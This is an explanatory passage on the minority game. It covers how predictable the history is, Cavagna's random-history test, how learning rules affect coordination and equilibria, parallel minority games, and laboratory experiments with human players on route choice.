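Some of the improvement on coin tossing may not come from coordination either. Savit and colleagues point out that in a small group, the fixed tables limit how players can divide after each history, which lowers σ slightly even without learning. Coordination almost disappears when memory is very long. At M = 11, Manuca and colleagues found that the winning sides were nearly what they would have been if the 101 players had tossed a coin each round to choose between their two tables. These players do about as well as coin-tossers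 because their tables are random and their learning contributes almost nothing.

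## What the shared history can tell the players

A lookup table can help its owner only if the history helps to predict the next winning side. To check, researchers group a game's rounds by the preceding history and count how often each side won. If side 1 won 70% of the rounds that followed the history 011, a table with a 1 in that row would have been right more often than a coin toss. If each side won half of those rounds, a 0 and a 1 would have done equally well.

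Physicists combine the results for all histories into one number, the predictability H. It uses the net attendance A instead of the winning side:

H = the average over all histories of (the mean of A after that history)²

For example, suppose 101 players have a memory of one round, and A averages +6 after the history 0 and −2 after the history 1. Then H is (36 + 4)/2 = 20. Squaring the averages keeps the +6 and −2 from partly cancelling. Challet and Marsili give more weight to histories that come up more often.

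σ² is the sum of H and the variation of A around its mean after each history, which the history does not help to forecast. If σ² is 101 in this example, the same as for coin-tossers, about a fifth of the fluctuation is predictable. H can be zero even when σ² is very large, because A can swing widely after each history and still average zero.

### Four digits and five digits

Savit and colleagues ran this test on a game with 101 players, two tables each and a memory of four rounds. After each of the 16 possible histories, side 1 won half the time. When they sorted the same rounds by the last five winners instead of the last four, one side won more often after some histories. The players' choices had created this pattern, but the players could not use it because their tables covered only the last four winners.

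A smaller case shows how this can happen. Suppose players have a memory of one round and the winners repeat the sequence 1, 1, 0, 0, as in the first four rounds of the three-player game described earlier. After either a 0 or a 1, each side wins half the time, so a one-digit table can't predict the next winner better than chance. But the last two winners determine the next one, which is always the opposite of the earlier of the two.

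Wawrzyniak and Wislicki found that games with a short memory and many players mostly follow circuits that pass along every arrow in the network of histories once before repeating any. Each history therefore comes up twice per circuit, and each side wins once after it. There is only one such circuit with M = 1, and there are two with M = 2. With M = 4 there are 2,048, and in each of them every sequence of five winning sides occurs exactly once. If the players went round the same circuit every time, the last five winning sides would always determine the next. In practice the circuit can change, so the last five give an imperfect forecast.

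The split after four digits is closer to even than chance would make it. Over 10,000 rounds, each of the 16 histories comes up about 625 times. If coin tosses decided the winners, side 1's share of wins after a given history would typically differ from 50% by about two percentage points. Manuca and colleagues point out that these small deviations are missing.

With a memory of five rounds (M = 5), the two sides still won equally often after each five-digit history, although the 101 players were already wasting fewer places than if they had tossed coins. From M = 6, one side won more often after some histories. Some players won significantly more than half the time, but only when M was at least 6.

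### How learning uses up a pattern

Suppose side 1 wins more often than side 0 after the history 01. Tables with a 1 in that row gain points on the others, so some players switch to them. Side 1 then becomes more crowded after 01 and wins less often. This continues until both sides win equally often and the row no longer gives players a reason to switch. Challet and colleagues proved that players who learn in this way make H as small as their tables allow.

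In the crowded phase there are enough players to remove the pattern after every history at once, so H is zero. Both sides win equally often after each history, which is why physicists call the phase symmetric, as *Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game* explains. Above the critical value, one side has an advantage.

The way players score their tables determines what they even out. Under the linear payoff, a table's score depends on the size of A, so the mean of A goes to zero. Under the one-point rule, the two sides' numbers of wins even out, and the mean of A may stay slightly off zero. Yeung and Zhang find that the shares of wins are closer to one half with one-point scoring.

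The two-step cycle from the previous section explains why the match is so exact. Every second time a history appears, the result is the opposite of the one before. This evens the two sides' wins after that history, so they never differ by more than one.

This also means that the history can help a player who keeps better records, though not one who relies on a lookup table. If a player noted how often each history had come up and which side won the last time it did, they could avoid the crowd at every second appearance and win nearly all of those rounds. They would also win about half of the remaining rounds, so about three rounds in four overall, as long as the others went on learning as before. No lookup table can express this rule, because the rule can give different choices after the same history.

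Each table is right half the time, but players switch to it just after it has been right, and so just before it is wrong. Manuca and colleagues describe the information available to these players as, in effect, negative. They do worse by following it than by ignoring it, which is why the players with the fewest chances to switch did best.

### What stays predictable with a long memory

When there are few players per history, they cannot remove every pattern. What remains comes mostly from the way the program dealt the tables.

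Suppose that after a certain history, 28 of 101 players have a 0 in both their tables and 21 have a 1 in both, a typical imbalance for a group of this size. The other 52 can choose either side. If each of them picks one of their two tables at random, an average of 54 players choose side 0, and side 1 wins about 83% of the time. A player who can choose either side would do well to choose side 1 after this history, but their table with a 1 here may make worse choices after other histories.

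Manuca and colleagues measured this imbalance for every history and compared it with how often each side won. The two agreed more closely as the memory got longer. By M = 8, the winning chances were within a few per cent of what they would be if every player chose at random between their two tables. In that limit, the committed players account for half of σ² and the random choices for the other half, so H is about N/2.

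So the history becomes more informative as the players become less coordinated, even though σ² is approaching the coin-toss benchmark at the same time. Each player is in effect tossing a coin between two fixed tables rather than between the two sides, and the fixed part of their behaviour shows in the record. Two successive appearances of a history have different winners only a third of the time when players toss coins between tables, compared with half the time when they toss coins between sides.

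A player can profit from these remaining patterns, but only at others' expense, since the players together always lose more often than they win. *Structure-preserving desynchronization of minority games* (2009) notes that players gain on average only if they are very good at exploiting the predictable patterns that others leave. Manuca and colleagues found that these are the players whose tables make them choose differently from everyone else.

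### Replacing the history with random digits

In *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game*, the physicist Andrea Cavagna tested whether the players learn from the past, as they seem to. His program makes up a new random history every round and shows it to all the players, so the digits have no connection with who won earlier. The other rules stay the same.

With 101 players, and averaging over 100 deals of the tables, Cavagna found the same fluctuations as in the original game, including the dip below the coin-toss benchmark. The dip was again shallower when players had more tables, and changing the number of players had the same effect as before.

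Thinking of the history as a label makes the result easier to understand. In the two-step cycle, players react to who won the last time they saw the same label, such as 01. The cycle is the same whether 01 correctly records the last two winners or is a random number that everyone sees. The program could just as well show one of 37 colours, if each table had 37 rows.

Cavagna then gave each player a different random history. The coordination disappeared, and the group did as well as coin-tossers, whatever the memory or the number of tables. This fits the idea that the shared history acts as a label, because about half the rows in a long table contain a 1, so a player who reads a random row that nobody else is reading is effectively tossing a private coin.

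Cavagna concluded that players need only have the same information, whether it is true or false. In his view, players in this model cannot forecast anything from earlier rounds.

The need for shared information applies when everyone competes with everyone else. In *The Local Minority Game*, players interact only with others nearby, and each has their own history rather than a private random number. The group still behaves collectively because of how the players are arranged in space.

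### Some histories come up more often

Challet and Marsili replied in 2000 that the real history does matter. They showed that the results depend on how often each history occurs. Cavagna's program made all histories equally common, whereas in the original game the players' choices determine which ones come up.

In the crowded phase, each side wins half the time after every history, so the game is equally likely to move to either of the two possible next histories. In the long run, all histories are equally common, as they are in Cavagna's program. In the uncrowded phase, one side wins more often than the other after some histories. If side 1 wins 83% of the time after 011, as in the example above, 011 leads to 111 much more often than to 110. These biases make some histories common and others rare.

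The players then face fewer than 2^M histories in practice, which amounts to a smaller α. In the uncrowded phase, a smaller α means less waste. In simulations with M = 8, averaged over 200 deals, σ² and H were both lower with real histories than with random ones. Challet and Marsili's calculations agreed well with these simulations.

They also worked out that the two versions would give the same results if the program drew random histories at the same frequencies as in the real game. But nobody knows those frequencies in advance, because they depend on the tables in that particular deal and on how the players use them.

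The mathematician Ton Coolen later solved the game with real histories for very large groups. In *Generating functional analysis of Minority Games with real market histories*, he found that the critical value of α is the same for real and random histories, so the value of 0.3374 that physicists had calculated with random histories holds for both. According to his approximate formulas, when memory is very long, a history typically comes up about 60% more or less often than average.

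Coolen also pointed out that Cavagna's random histories are easy to recognise as false. If the history is 011 in one round, the next must be 110 or 111, because only one digit is new. Cavagna's program might show 000 instead. Adding a single random digit to the end of the history each round avoids this, because the false record is then consistent from one round to the next.

### The order of histories matters too

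In *Memory Is Relevant In The Symmetric Phase Of The Minority Game*, Ho, Man and colleagues found that real histories produced larger fluctuations than random ones when α was below about 0.2, and that the gap widened as the group grew. They were testing Challet and Marsili's claim that real and random histories give the same fluctuations in the crowded phase. They used up to 3,232 players and values of α down to 0.01, and averaged each result over 1,000 runs.

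Earlier simulations missed this because they used 101 players. With a group that small, α is below 0.2 only for memories of one to four rounds. Results there also vary widely from one deal to another, and this variation hid the difference between the two kinds of history.

The gap arises because real histories come in a particular order. In the crowded phase, each run of 2^(M+1) rounds tends to bring all the tables back to the same score, so the game in effect starts over. When histories are random, some come up three times in that many rounds and others not at all, so the scores drift apart and players are more likely to stay with one table. Fewer players then switch in response to the last result, which makes the crowd smaller.

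Hung and Liaw, in *Effective memory of the minority game*, worked out how much difference the order makes. They started from the leftover points described in the previous section, which make players less likely to follow the last winner. With random histories, about half of all histories have a leftover point at any time. With real histories, the leftover points cancel towards the end of each run, so the crowds in those rounds are especially large.

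They compared real and random histories with a third kind, in which the program cycles through all the histories in a fixed order. The table, calculated from their results, gives the extra fluctuation due to crowds in a game with 20,001 players as a multiple of its value with random histories.

| Memory M | Random histories | Real histories | Histories in a fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
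| 6 | 1 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

When Hung and Liaw checked their calculation against simulations for M = 6, it was accurate for random histories and slightly too low for real ones. The figures for real histories may therefore understate the effect.

These results also qualify the finding that σ²/N depends only on α. Ho and colleagues found that this holds for random histories in the crowded phase. With real histories and the same small α, σ²/N is higher for larger groups. The formula 1 + 0.32/α from the previous section ignores the order in which histories occur, so it describes the game with random histories better than it describes the original game.

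The real record therefore has opposite effects in the two phases:

| α | Fluctuations with real histories, compared with random ones |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.2 | larger, especially in big groups |
| From about 0.2 to the critical value | no difference found |
| Above the critical value | smaller |

### What survives of Cavagna's claim

If all the players see the same random signal instead of a true record, the group can still beat coin-tossers, still has a best memory length, and still switches from one phase to the other at the same critical value. Much of Cavagna's claim that the main features of the game are completely independent of memory therefore holds up, though the claim is too strong.

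Real and random histories do not give the same results in every version of the game. Johnson and colleagues studied a bar with 30 places, where play gets stuck only with real histories. A run of crowded weeks can lock players in only if their own choices produce the next history. Coolen lists other exceptions, including games in which players score their tables differently or have memories of different lengths.

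Cavagna's remark about forecasting is also too strong. In the uncrowded phase, H is above zero with random histories too, so a player who knows the signal can predict the winner better than chance. The signal determines which row of their tables the other players read, and more of them are committed to one side in some rows than in others. This makes the forecast possible without any connection between past and future winners.

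The game has two kinds of memory, the history and the virtual points, and Cavagna replaced only the history. The points still came from real results, and without them the players would have no reason to prefer one of their tables to the other. So it is fair to say that the players learn from the past if this means finding out which of their tables works best against this particular group, but misleading if it means discovering how one sequence of winners leads to the next.

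Players can do even better with a random signal than with a true record of past rounds. *Effect of detailed information in Minority Game* (Sasidevan, 2015) told players how many people had been on the smaller side in each of the last few rounds, instead of only which side it was. In large groups of any size, the best memory was then two rounds. With one round the group did badly, and with more than two it behaved as if everyone chose at random. But when the program showed players a single size drawn at random from all the possible ones, they did better than with any real record.

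The number of histories that come up in practice probably explains this. Among 1,001 players, the smaller side can have any size from 0 to 500, but if the players choose sides roughly at random, it nearly always has one of the 30 or so sizes just below 500. One round of real sizes therefore gives about 30 histories, two rounds give about 1,000 and three give about 30,000. These correspond to α values of about 0.03, 1 and 30, so only two rounds put α near the best range. A size drawn at random from 0 to 500 gives 501 equally common histories, or an α of 0.5, which is closer to the critical value than any of those three values.

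### Is the crowded phase an efficient market?

Savit and colleagues compared the crowded phase to an efficient market, in which traders have already used all the available information and nobody can make a predictable profit from it. The game can be read as a market in which one side buys and the other sells. When most people are buying, the price is high and the few sellers do well. Kets describes the crowded phase as informationally efficient but socially inefficient, because the players can get nothing more from the history and yet leave many winning places unfilled. The uncrowded phase is the reverse. In his foreword to the physicists' book, Arthur highlighted a suggestion by Challet, Marsili and Zhang that traders may keep entering a market while there is information left to exploit, and stop when their number reaches the critical value. Speculators would then look for markets with few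 traders, and markets might "hover on the edge of efficiency". The basic game cannot show this, since its players must take part in every round and lose on average whatever their number. Showing it requires a version in which players can stay out when they do not expect to gain. Yeung and Zhang report that such versions also reproduce some features of real prices, such as calm and turbulent periods.

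A more basic objection is that traders do not always want to be in the minority. Someone who buys with the crowd makes money if the price keeps rising and they sell in time. Yeung and Zhang describe a model by Marsili in which some traders expect price movements to reverse and others expect them to continue. The first group is playing a minority game and the second a majority game, and whichever group is larger makes its expectation come true. In another model, the $-game, a trader's choice earns points according to what the price does in the next round. Buying pushes up the price, which rewards buyers and encourages them to buy again, so the model produces bubbles unless traders have limited money or worry about risk. Whether traders who learn a pattern eliminate it or strengthen it therefore depends on which choices make money, and the minority game covers only the case where following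 the crowd loses money.

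## Why the players' learning rule misses the equilibria

The players of the original game could fill more of the winning places with the tables they hold. Marsili and colleagues trace much of this shortfall to how players score the tables they are not using. A player gives an unused table the points it would have earned if everyone's choices, including the player's own, had stayed the same. But using that table might have put the player on the other side, which would have changed the net attendance A by 2.

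Suppose 40 players choose +1 and 61 choose −1, so A is −21. Under the linear payoff, a player who chose −1 loses 21 points. If this player's other table named +1, the player credits it with 21 points, but using it would have made the split 41 to 60 and earned only 19. Whenever the two tables disagree, the player overcredits the unused one by 2 points, whichever side wins. Two random tables disagree after half of all histories, so the unused table gains about one undeserved point per round. If each winner instead gets one point, the same error appears only after the closest splits, as in the three-player game described earlier.

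Marsili and colleagues compared these "naive" players with players who allow for the impact of their own choice on A. Both kinds keep a few tables and favor those with the best scores, and neither tries to work out what other players are thinking.

### Where the two kinds of player end up

A player who allows for their own impact helps the group by improving their own payoff. In the example, moving from −1 to +1 turns a loss of 21 into a gain of 19, which raises the player's payoff by 40 and reduces A² by 80, from 441 to 361. Under the linear payoff, A² always falls by twice the amount the moving player gains in that round. Likewise, when a player switches tables, σ² falls by twice the increase in that player's average payoff.

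These players therefore push σ² down until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by switching tables while the others keep theirs. Each player ends up using only one of their tables. There are many such equilibria, and the players' starting scores determine which one they reach.

Naive players reduce the predictability H instead. A player who alternates between tables contributes less to the average of A after each history, which lowers H, but the alternation adds variation around that average, which raises σ².

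Marsili and colleagues connect the two quantities with a formula for large groups:

σ²/N ≈ H/N + 1 − G

G measures how consistently players stick to one table. Each player's score is found by squaring the share of rounds in which they use each table and adding up the squares, and G is the average score. A player who always uses the same table scores 1, one who splits their rounds 70–30 between two tables scores 0.58, and one who uses two tables equally scores 0.5.

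The term 1 − G comes from players switching between their tables. If a player uses one table for a share q of the rounds, their choice has variance 4q(1 − q) after histories where the two tables disagree and zero where they agree. The average over all histories is 2q(1 − q), which equals 1 − q² − (1 − q)². If players switch independently of each other, these variances add up to N(1 − G).

The first four columns below come from solving the equations of Marsili and colleagues for two tables per player, a very large group and random histories. The last column is their approximate lower limit for a Nash equilibrium. Simulated players who allowed for their own impact came close to this limit.

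| α | H/N | 1 − G | σ²/N, naive players | σ²/N, lower limit in a Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 (critical) | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.68 |

At the critical value, H is zero and all the remaining fluctuation comes from players switching between their two tables. About 34% of the players still switch, and the rest have settled on one table. The number who switch equals the number of histories, which is just enough to cancel the imbalance after each history.

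In a Nash equilibrium G is 1, so σ² equals H and the same side always wins after a given history. A newcomer with the right table could profit from this, but the existing players cannot, because none of them holds a table that would do better overall than the one they already use.

Players who allow for their own impact do even better with the real history than with random ones. Because they stop switching tables, the game repeats a fixed cycle. The number of histories in the cycle grows only as the square root of 2^M, which makes the effective α very small and almost eliminates the waste.

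Extra tables always reduce σ² in a Nash equilibrium. A naive player in the uncrowded phase would also gain from an extra table, but if all the naive players take one, the group moves towards the crowded phase and wastes more. Marsili and colleagues compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource by each taking a little more of it.

### Why one player's impact matters in a large group

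One player among 10,001 has a tiny effect on the total, but ignoring it matters because players use the scores to compare two tables, and the real difference between two tables is also small. A is typically around √N in size, positive after some histories and negative after others, so most of a table's gains and losses cancel out over the 2^M histories. This leaves an average of around √N/√(2^M) points per round, or 1/√α. When α is 1, this is about one point, the same size as the undeserved bonus the unplayed table gets when players ignore their own effect. This holds for any group size as long as the number of histories grows in proportion.

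A naive player thus stays with the better table only if it beats the other by more than about one point per round. Otherwise the unused table's score catches up and the player switches to it, but it does worse once it is in use. Marsili and colleagues compare this to Murphy's law.

Lo, Hui and Johnson, in *Theory of the evolutionary minority game*, isolated own impact in a game without private tables. All players see a shared record of which side won the last time each history came up. Each player follows this record with a personal probability p and otherwise does the opposite. Winners gain a point and losers lose one, and a player whose score falls below −4 draws a new p close to the old one. In the long run, a player's chance of winning is

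1/2 − 2p(1 − p) × E

where E is the probability that the other N − 1 players split evenly. An outsider who bet on the result without taking part would win half the time. A participant wins less often because, as with coin-tossers, either choice loses when the others split evenly. The loss is greatest at p = 1/2 and disappears at 0 and 1, so players gather at the two extremes.

The gap between participant and outsider shrinks as 1/√N, but players gather at the extremes just as strongly in large groups. The number of players at each value of p is inversely proportional to how quickly players lose points there. A larger group reduces all these losses by the same factor, so the proportions stay the same.

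### What is left of Arthur's contrast

Arthur associated equilibrium with deduction and described induction as what people do when deduction fails. In the model of Marsili and colleagues, both kinds of player reason inductively, yet one kind reaches a Nash equilibrium. The two kinds differ only in whether their scores account for the effect of their own choices on the outcome. Inductive reasoning therefore does not by itself keep players from reaching equilibrium.

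Arthur could accept this without giving up his main point. Marsili and colleagues agree that nobody could deduce these equilibria. The number of equilibria grows exponentially with the number of players, and even perfect reasoners would not know which one the others had in mind. The learners settle on one only because of their starting scores. They also choose among a few imperfect hypotheses by how well each has done, which is how Arthur said people reason.

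To allow for their own impact under the linear payoff, players need to know the headcounts, but the original game announces only the winning side. Arthur's bar-goers do know the attendance, so someone who stayed home when 59 people came could work out that going would have made it 60. But Arthur's simulation compares each forecast with the actual attendance and makes no such correction.

Time is another problem. Scores change systematically only over about as many rounds as there are histories, so with a five-week memory each small step towards equilibrium takes about 32 weeks. In *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, a review of economic models, the physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud (2026) separates whether an equilibrium exists from whether people can reach it in a reasonable time, and argues that only equilibria they can reach matter to an economy. By this standard, Marsili and colleagues have shown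 that learners can reach an equilibrium if they have the headcounts and enough time, but not that bar-goers would.

### How the rule compares with standard learning models

Kets classifies the minority game as a congestion game, in which the value of an option depends on how many people choose it. Every congestion game has a "potential", a number that, when one player switches options, changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. For the linear minority game it is −A²/2, which is why A² fell by 80 when one player gained 40. If players switch one at a time, and only when switching improves their own payoff, the potential rises until they reach an equilibrium.

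Several standard learning rules are known to converge in such games. In reinforcement learning, a player becomes more likely to repeat choices that paid well. Kets reports that this rule leads to a pure-strategy equilibrium in the market entry game, where people choose whether to enter a market of limited size, much as in the bar problem. In fictitious play, players keep a record of what the others have done and choose the best reply to it. Their beliefs converge to an equilibrium in every congestion game. Kets and Voorneveld studied a third rule, the replicator dynamic, in which choices that do better than a player's average become more frequent. In the minority game, only the equilibria with at most one randomizing player are stable under this rule.

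The naive rule combines parts of these models. Like fictitious play, it credits an unused option with what it would have earned. Experiments suggest that people do learn from such missed payoffs, but calculating them correctly takes more information and effort. Kets argues that ignoring one's own impact is a plausible shortcut for people of limited ability. Reinforcement learners avoid the error without this calculation because they score only the choices they make, and those payoffs already include their own impact.

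However, players' beliefs can converge to an equilibrium even when their choices don't follow it. If 101 people all start with the same belief, fictitious play can make them switch sides together every round. Each sees the others choose each side half the time, so their beliefs approach the coin-toss equilibrium while everybody loses.

Most of these results also concern choices between the two sides, not between lookup tables. Kets writes that minority game players coordinate completely when they allow for their own impact. This holds for players who can choose either side after every history. Players restricted to two random tables each reach an equilibrium in which, at α = 1, σ² is still at least about a fifth of the coin-toss benchmark, although the most even split possible would make σ² equal to 1.

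### Choosing tables with some noise

In the original game, a player always uses the table with the most points, even if it leads by only one point. In a 1999 version by Cavagna and three colleagues, the probability of using a table is instead proportional to e^(ΓU), where U is the table's score and Γ determines how strongly players respond to scores. With Γ = 0.1 and two tables, a player uses the leading table 52% of the time if it leads by one point and 88% of the time if it leads by 20.

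Yeung and Zhang report that this noise reduces the fluctuation in the crowded phase but does not change it in the uncrowded phase. H does not depend on Γ in either phase. The noise reduces the fluctuation because the players who crowd together in the two-step cycle all respond to the same last result, and few of them switch at once if a one-point lead barely changes their behavior. Starting some tables with extra points also reduces the fluctuation in the crowded phase.

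The formula for σ²/N shows how much noise can help. If players in a large group learn slowly enough, their switches become independent and H is zero throughout the crowded phase, so σ²/N equals 1 − G. With two tables G is at least 0.5, so the fluctuation is at most half the coin-toss benchmark. When 101 players with a memory of two rounds always use their leading table, the fluctuation is about eight times the benchmark.

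Noise requires no extra information, but it takes time. Marsili and colleagues find that Γ has to be well below 1/2^M for their theory to hold in the crowded phase. According to Yeung and Zhang, the game takes on the order of N/Γ rounds to settle, or about 10,000 rounds for 101 players with Γ = 0.01. Noise also doesn't correct the scoring error. Players avoid the crowding, but they still give unused tables an undeserved bonus, which keeps them from reaching an equilibrium.

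### Letting losers switch at random

Players can do much better without tables. In *A New Stochastic Strategy for the Minority Game* (Reents, Metzler and Kinzel, 2000), winners repeat their choice and each loser switches sides with a small probability p. If p = 2x/N, about x players switch each round, and in a large group

σ² = 1 + 4x + (4/3)x²

When one player switches sides per round on average, σ² is about 6.3 whether there are 101 players or 1,001. When players toss coins, σ² equals the number of players, N. Even players who allow for their own impact cannot get σ² as low as 6.3 when α is well above the critical value, because their σ² grows in proportion to N.

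The rule fails if losers are too likely to switch sides. Suppose there are 1,001 players and each loser switches with probability p = 0.4. The group ends up split about 626 to 375. About 250 of the 626 losers then switch, which puts about 625 players on the side that was smaller. The larger side therefore alternates every round, and σ² is more than 60 times the coin-toss benchmark.

Reents and colleagues point out that the rule is equivalent to giving each player one table and changing each entry with probability p when it loses. The average waste is then the same for any memory length. Ordinary players are therefore limited by their fixed tables, not by reacting to past results. According to the thesis *Neural Networks, Game Theory and Time Series Generation*, the rule with a small p also keeps working when some players follow other rules. The next winning side may be predictable, but the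 split is so close that anyone who joins the smaller side turns it into the larger one.

To choose p, losers need to know only that they lost and roughly how many people are playing. In the rule of Dhar and colleagues, the switching probability depends on the size of the majority. This rule works much faster but requires the exact headcounts. *Local and global optimization in Parallel Minority Games* (Biswas, Yaramati and colleagues, 2026) describes a third version, in which players guess the excess and reduce their guess over time.

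| What sets the switching probability | Rounds needed to reach a close split |
|---|---|
| A small fixed number | grows as √N |
| A guess at the excess that shrinks over time | grows as log N |
| The published headcounts | grows as log log N |

Convergence is slow when p is small and fixed, because a random start typically leaves an excess proportional to √N and only a few players move each round.

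Once the split is as close as possible, the same people lose every round unless somebody switches. But if a few do switch, either a winner or a loser can gain by ignoring the rule, whatever the switching probabilities. Dhar and colleagues therefore have everyone, including the winners, switch with a small probability at this point. In one of their simulations with 2,001 players, about 32 switch on average, which makes the split slightly less even but gives others a chance to win, and wastes fewer places than a larger reshuffle would.

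### Replacing the worst player

Challet and Zhang's replacement experiments changed who was playing but kept the same learning rule. Replacing the worst player with a copy of the best reduced the swings when some copies received a new table, but made them enormous when the copies were exact.

Exact copying fails because it removes the differences between players. Eventually all players descend from one player and hold the same tables, although their scores may differ. If they have five tables each, all five give the same choice after one history in 16 on average, so everyone chooses the same side and nobody wins. If all histories were equally common, these rounds alone would raise σ² to N²/16, which is about 63 times the coin-toss benchmark for 1,001 players.

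Challet and Zhang also found that the average scores of all the tables grew more alike as the game went on. No table is good in itself, so the best player succeeds through luck and by holding a combination of tables that suits this particular group. Copying that player makes the combination more common and so less useful. New tables restore some variety, but even with them the swings stopped shrinking well short of the ideal.

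In the evolutionary game that Lo and colleagues studied, unsuccessful players change their own p instead of imitating the winners. The result depends on the stakes, though. Yeung and Zhang report that if a win earns only 0.97 points and a loss still takes away one, players gather around p = 1/2 instead of the extremes, so they choose almost as if by tossing a coin.

### Many minority games at once

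In an ordinary minority game, if no player can do better by switching alone, the split is as close as possible. This is not true in the parallel minority game, which researchers have studied intensively since 2025. In that game, each player can use only two of many places, assigned at random, and wants to be in the less crowded one. Each place is therefore part of many overlapping minority games, and the group does best when all places are equally full.

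Suppose three places hold 102, 101 and 100 players, and no player has both the first and the third as options. A player who moves from the first to the second finds 102 people there, including themselves, and gains nothing. A player who moves from the second to the third finds 101 and also gains nothing. But if both moves happened at once, all three places would hold 101.

Vemula and Biswas (2025), in *Efficient strategy for Parallel Minority Games*, simulated 101 places with an average of 21 to 151 players each. Each player chose between two places and, if the other seemed less crowded, switched with a probability that rose with the difference. When players knew the current numbers in both places, the group settled quickly but still fluctuated. At least when there were many players per place, the group did better if players knew only how full the other place had been on their last visit.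 With current numbers, players from many places rush to the same emptier one and overfill it. Players remember different past numbers, so fewer of them move to the same place at once.

Eventually every player remembers their other place as fuller than their present one, so nobody moves, even though the players could be spread more evenly.

In *Spin Glass Mapping of the Parallel Minority Game*, Tyagi, Das and colleagues (2026) describe these frozen states as ones that no player can improve alone. They show that evening out the numbers is mathematically the same as finding the lowest energy of a spin glass, a magnetic material whose atoms pull each other in conflicting directions. Such materials often get stuck in states where changing any one atom would not lower the energy. But this does not fully explain the freezing that Vemula and Biswas found. By their account, some players stay in the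 more crowded place only because their memory is out of date, so these players might gain by moving.

Tyagi and colleagues also note that finding the lowest energy of a spin glass is generally a very hard computing problem. This case is easier. A program given everyone's options could search for chains like the one in the example, which lead from one place to another with at least two fewer players. Moving one player along each link makes the numbers more even, and when no such chain is left, they are as even as possible. The players cannot do this because each sees only one link.

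The limits on where players can go matter in sparse games too. With random pairs, some group of players is almost certain to have fewer places to choose from than it has members, even before there are as many players as places. For example, if four players can choose only among the same three places, two of them have to share. Tyagi, Biswas and Chakraborti (2025) simulated 500 places with about one player for each in *Active-Absorbing Phase Transitions in the Parallel Minority Game*. Their reasoning that everyone can have a place to themselves as long as there are no more players than places is therefore too optimistic.

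Biswas and colleagues looked for a way to avoid freezing too early. Under their best rule, players know how full their own place is and whether their other place is emptier, but not by how much. The players guess the difference, starting at about 10 for a place with 101 people, and gradually reduce the guess to zero. At first, about 5% of the players in the more crowded of their two places switch in each step. The places ended up more evenly filled, with more players in the emptier of their two places, than when players knew both numbers. The remaining variance halved each time the players took eight times as long to reduce their guess.

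Biswas and colleagues conclude that partial information works better than full information. Their comparison does not quite establish this, because the players who knew both numbers did not reduce their switching over time, as the partially informed players did. Some of the advantage may come from reduced switching, which also helped in the crowded phase of the ordinary game. Having the fully informed players reduce their switching on the same schedule would separate the two effects.

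## People and language models playing minority games

To find out how people play the minority game, economists have paid volunteers to choose sides for many rounds in a laboratory. Unlike the simulated players, which are given lookup tables, the volunteers can follow any rule they like.

In *Coordination and Self-Organization in Minority Games*, Bottazzi and Devetag (2002) had people play in fixed groups of five for 100 rounds and paid everyone on the smaller side the same amount. Some groups saw only which side had won, while others saw how all five had chosen. Some groups also saw a longer list of past results than others.

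Five players who choose by coin toss produce an average of 1.56 winners per round, out of a possible two. The groups averaged more than this under every condition. In the published version of the study, *Competition and Coordination in Experimental Minority Games* (2007), Bottazzi and Devetag found the difference significant in most cases. Showing players each other's choices did not help, but also showing them results from before the last round seemed to.

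Many of the individuals repeated their previous choice more than half the time, especially if they could see everybody's choices, so they were not playing the equilibrium in which each player tosses a coin. Their choices depended more on their own earlier choices than on which side had won. A lookup table cannot represent this habit because its only input is the record of winning sides.

Kets adds that groups did best when the list of past results was of intermediate length. The lookup-table model also has a best memory length, but the length of the list is not the players' memory M, because people can remember results that are no longer on the screen. The model also has no crowded phase for a group of five, since even a memory of one round gives an α of 0.4, which is above the critical value.

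### Choosing between two roads

Selten, Schreckenberg and colleagues (2003), in *Experiments and Simulations on Day-to-Day Route Choice-Behaviour*, studied a related game with 18 students, who chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. The travel times were:

main road: 6 + 2 × (number of players on it)

side road: 12 + 3 × (number of players on it)

A player earned 40 points minus the travel time. The students did not know the formulas, only that the main road was faster when both roads had the same traffic. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, 12 players take the main road and 6 take the side road. Every trip then takes 30 and everyone earns 10 points, whereas in the minority game some players must lose.

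Six groups learned only their own travel time after each round, and six learned the time on both roads. The average number of players on the side road was 5.98 without the extra information and 6.06 with it, almost exactly the equilibrium number. But the split kept changing until the end, with a standard deviation between 1.53 and 1.94.

The game also has an equilibrium in which all 18 players choose at random, taking the side road with probability 0.318. The standard deviation would then be 1.98 and each player would earn 8.8 points per round on average. The students earned 9.11 points, or 9.24 with the extra information, which is slightly more than random players would earn but less than the 10 points of the pure-strategy equilibrium.

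The students also changed roads much less often than random players would. Groups averaged 4.8 changes per round, or 4.3 when the students knew both travel times, compared with about 7.8 for random players. In all 12 groups, students who changed more often tended to earn less, like the lookup-table players who switched tables too often.

Selten and colleagues looked for two ways of reacting to the last round. A direct responder changes roads after a bad result and stays after a good one. A contrarian responder does the reverse, expecting others to leave a crowded road and rush to an empty one. To tell them apart, the researchers calculated a Yule coefficient for each player:

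Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)

The numbers of times the player changed and stayed after a bad round are a and b, and c and d are the corresponding numbers after a good round. If someone changes after 30 of 50 bad rounds and after 10 of 40 good ones, Q is (900 − 200)/(900 + 200), or 0.64. Q is 1 for a player who always responds directly and −1 for one who always responds in the contrarian way.

They classed students with scores above 0.5 as direct responders (44%) and those with scores below −0.5 as contrarian (14%). The other 42% were neither.

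### Nine players and the effect of headcounts

Chmura, Pitz and Schreckenberg (2004), in *Minority Game*, used the same two-road story for a true minority game. Groups of nine people played 100 rounds, and everyone on the less crowded road earned 20 cents. Six groups learned only whether they had won, and another six also learned how many people had taken each road.

If nine players toss coins, the number on one road has a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard deviation averaged 1.38 in the groups without headcounts and 1.01 in the groups with them. Squared, these are about 85% and 45% of the coin-toss value, so the headcounts made a large difference.

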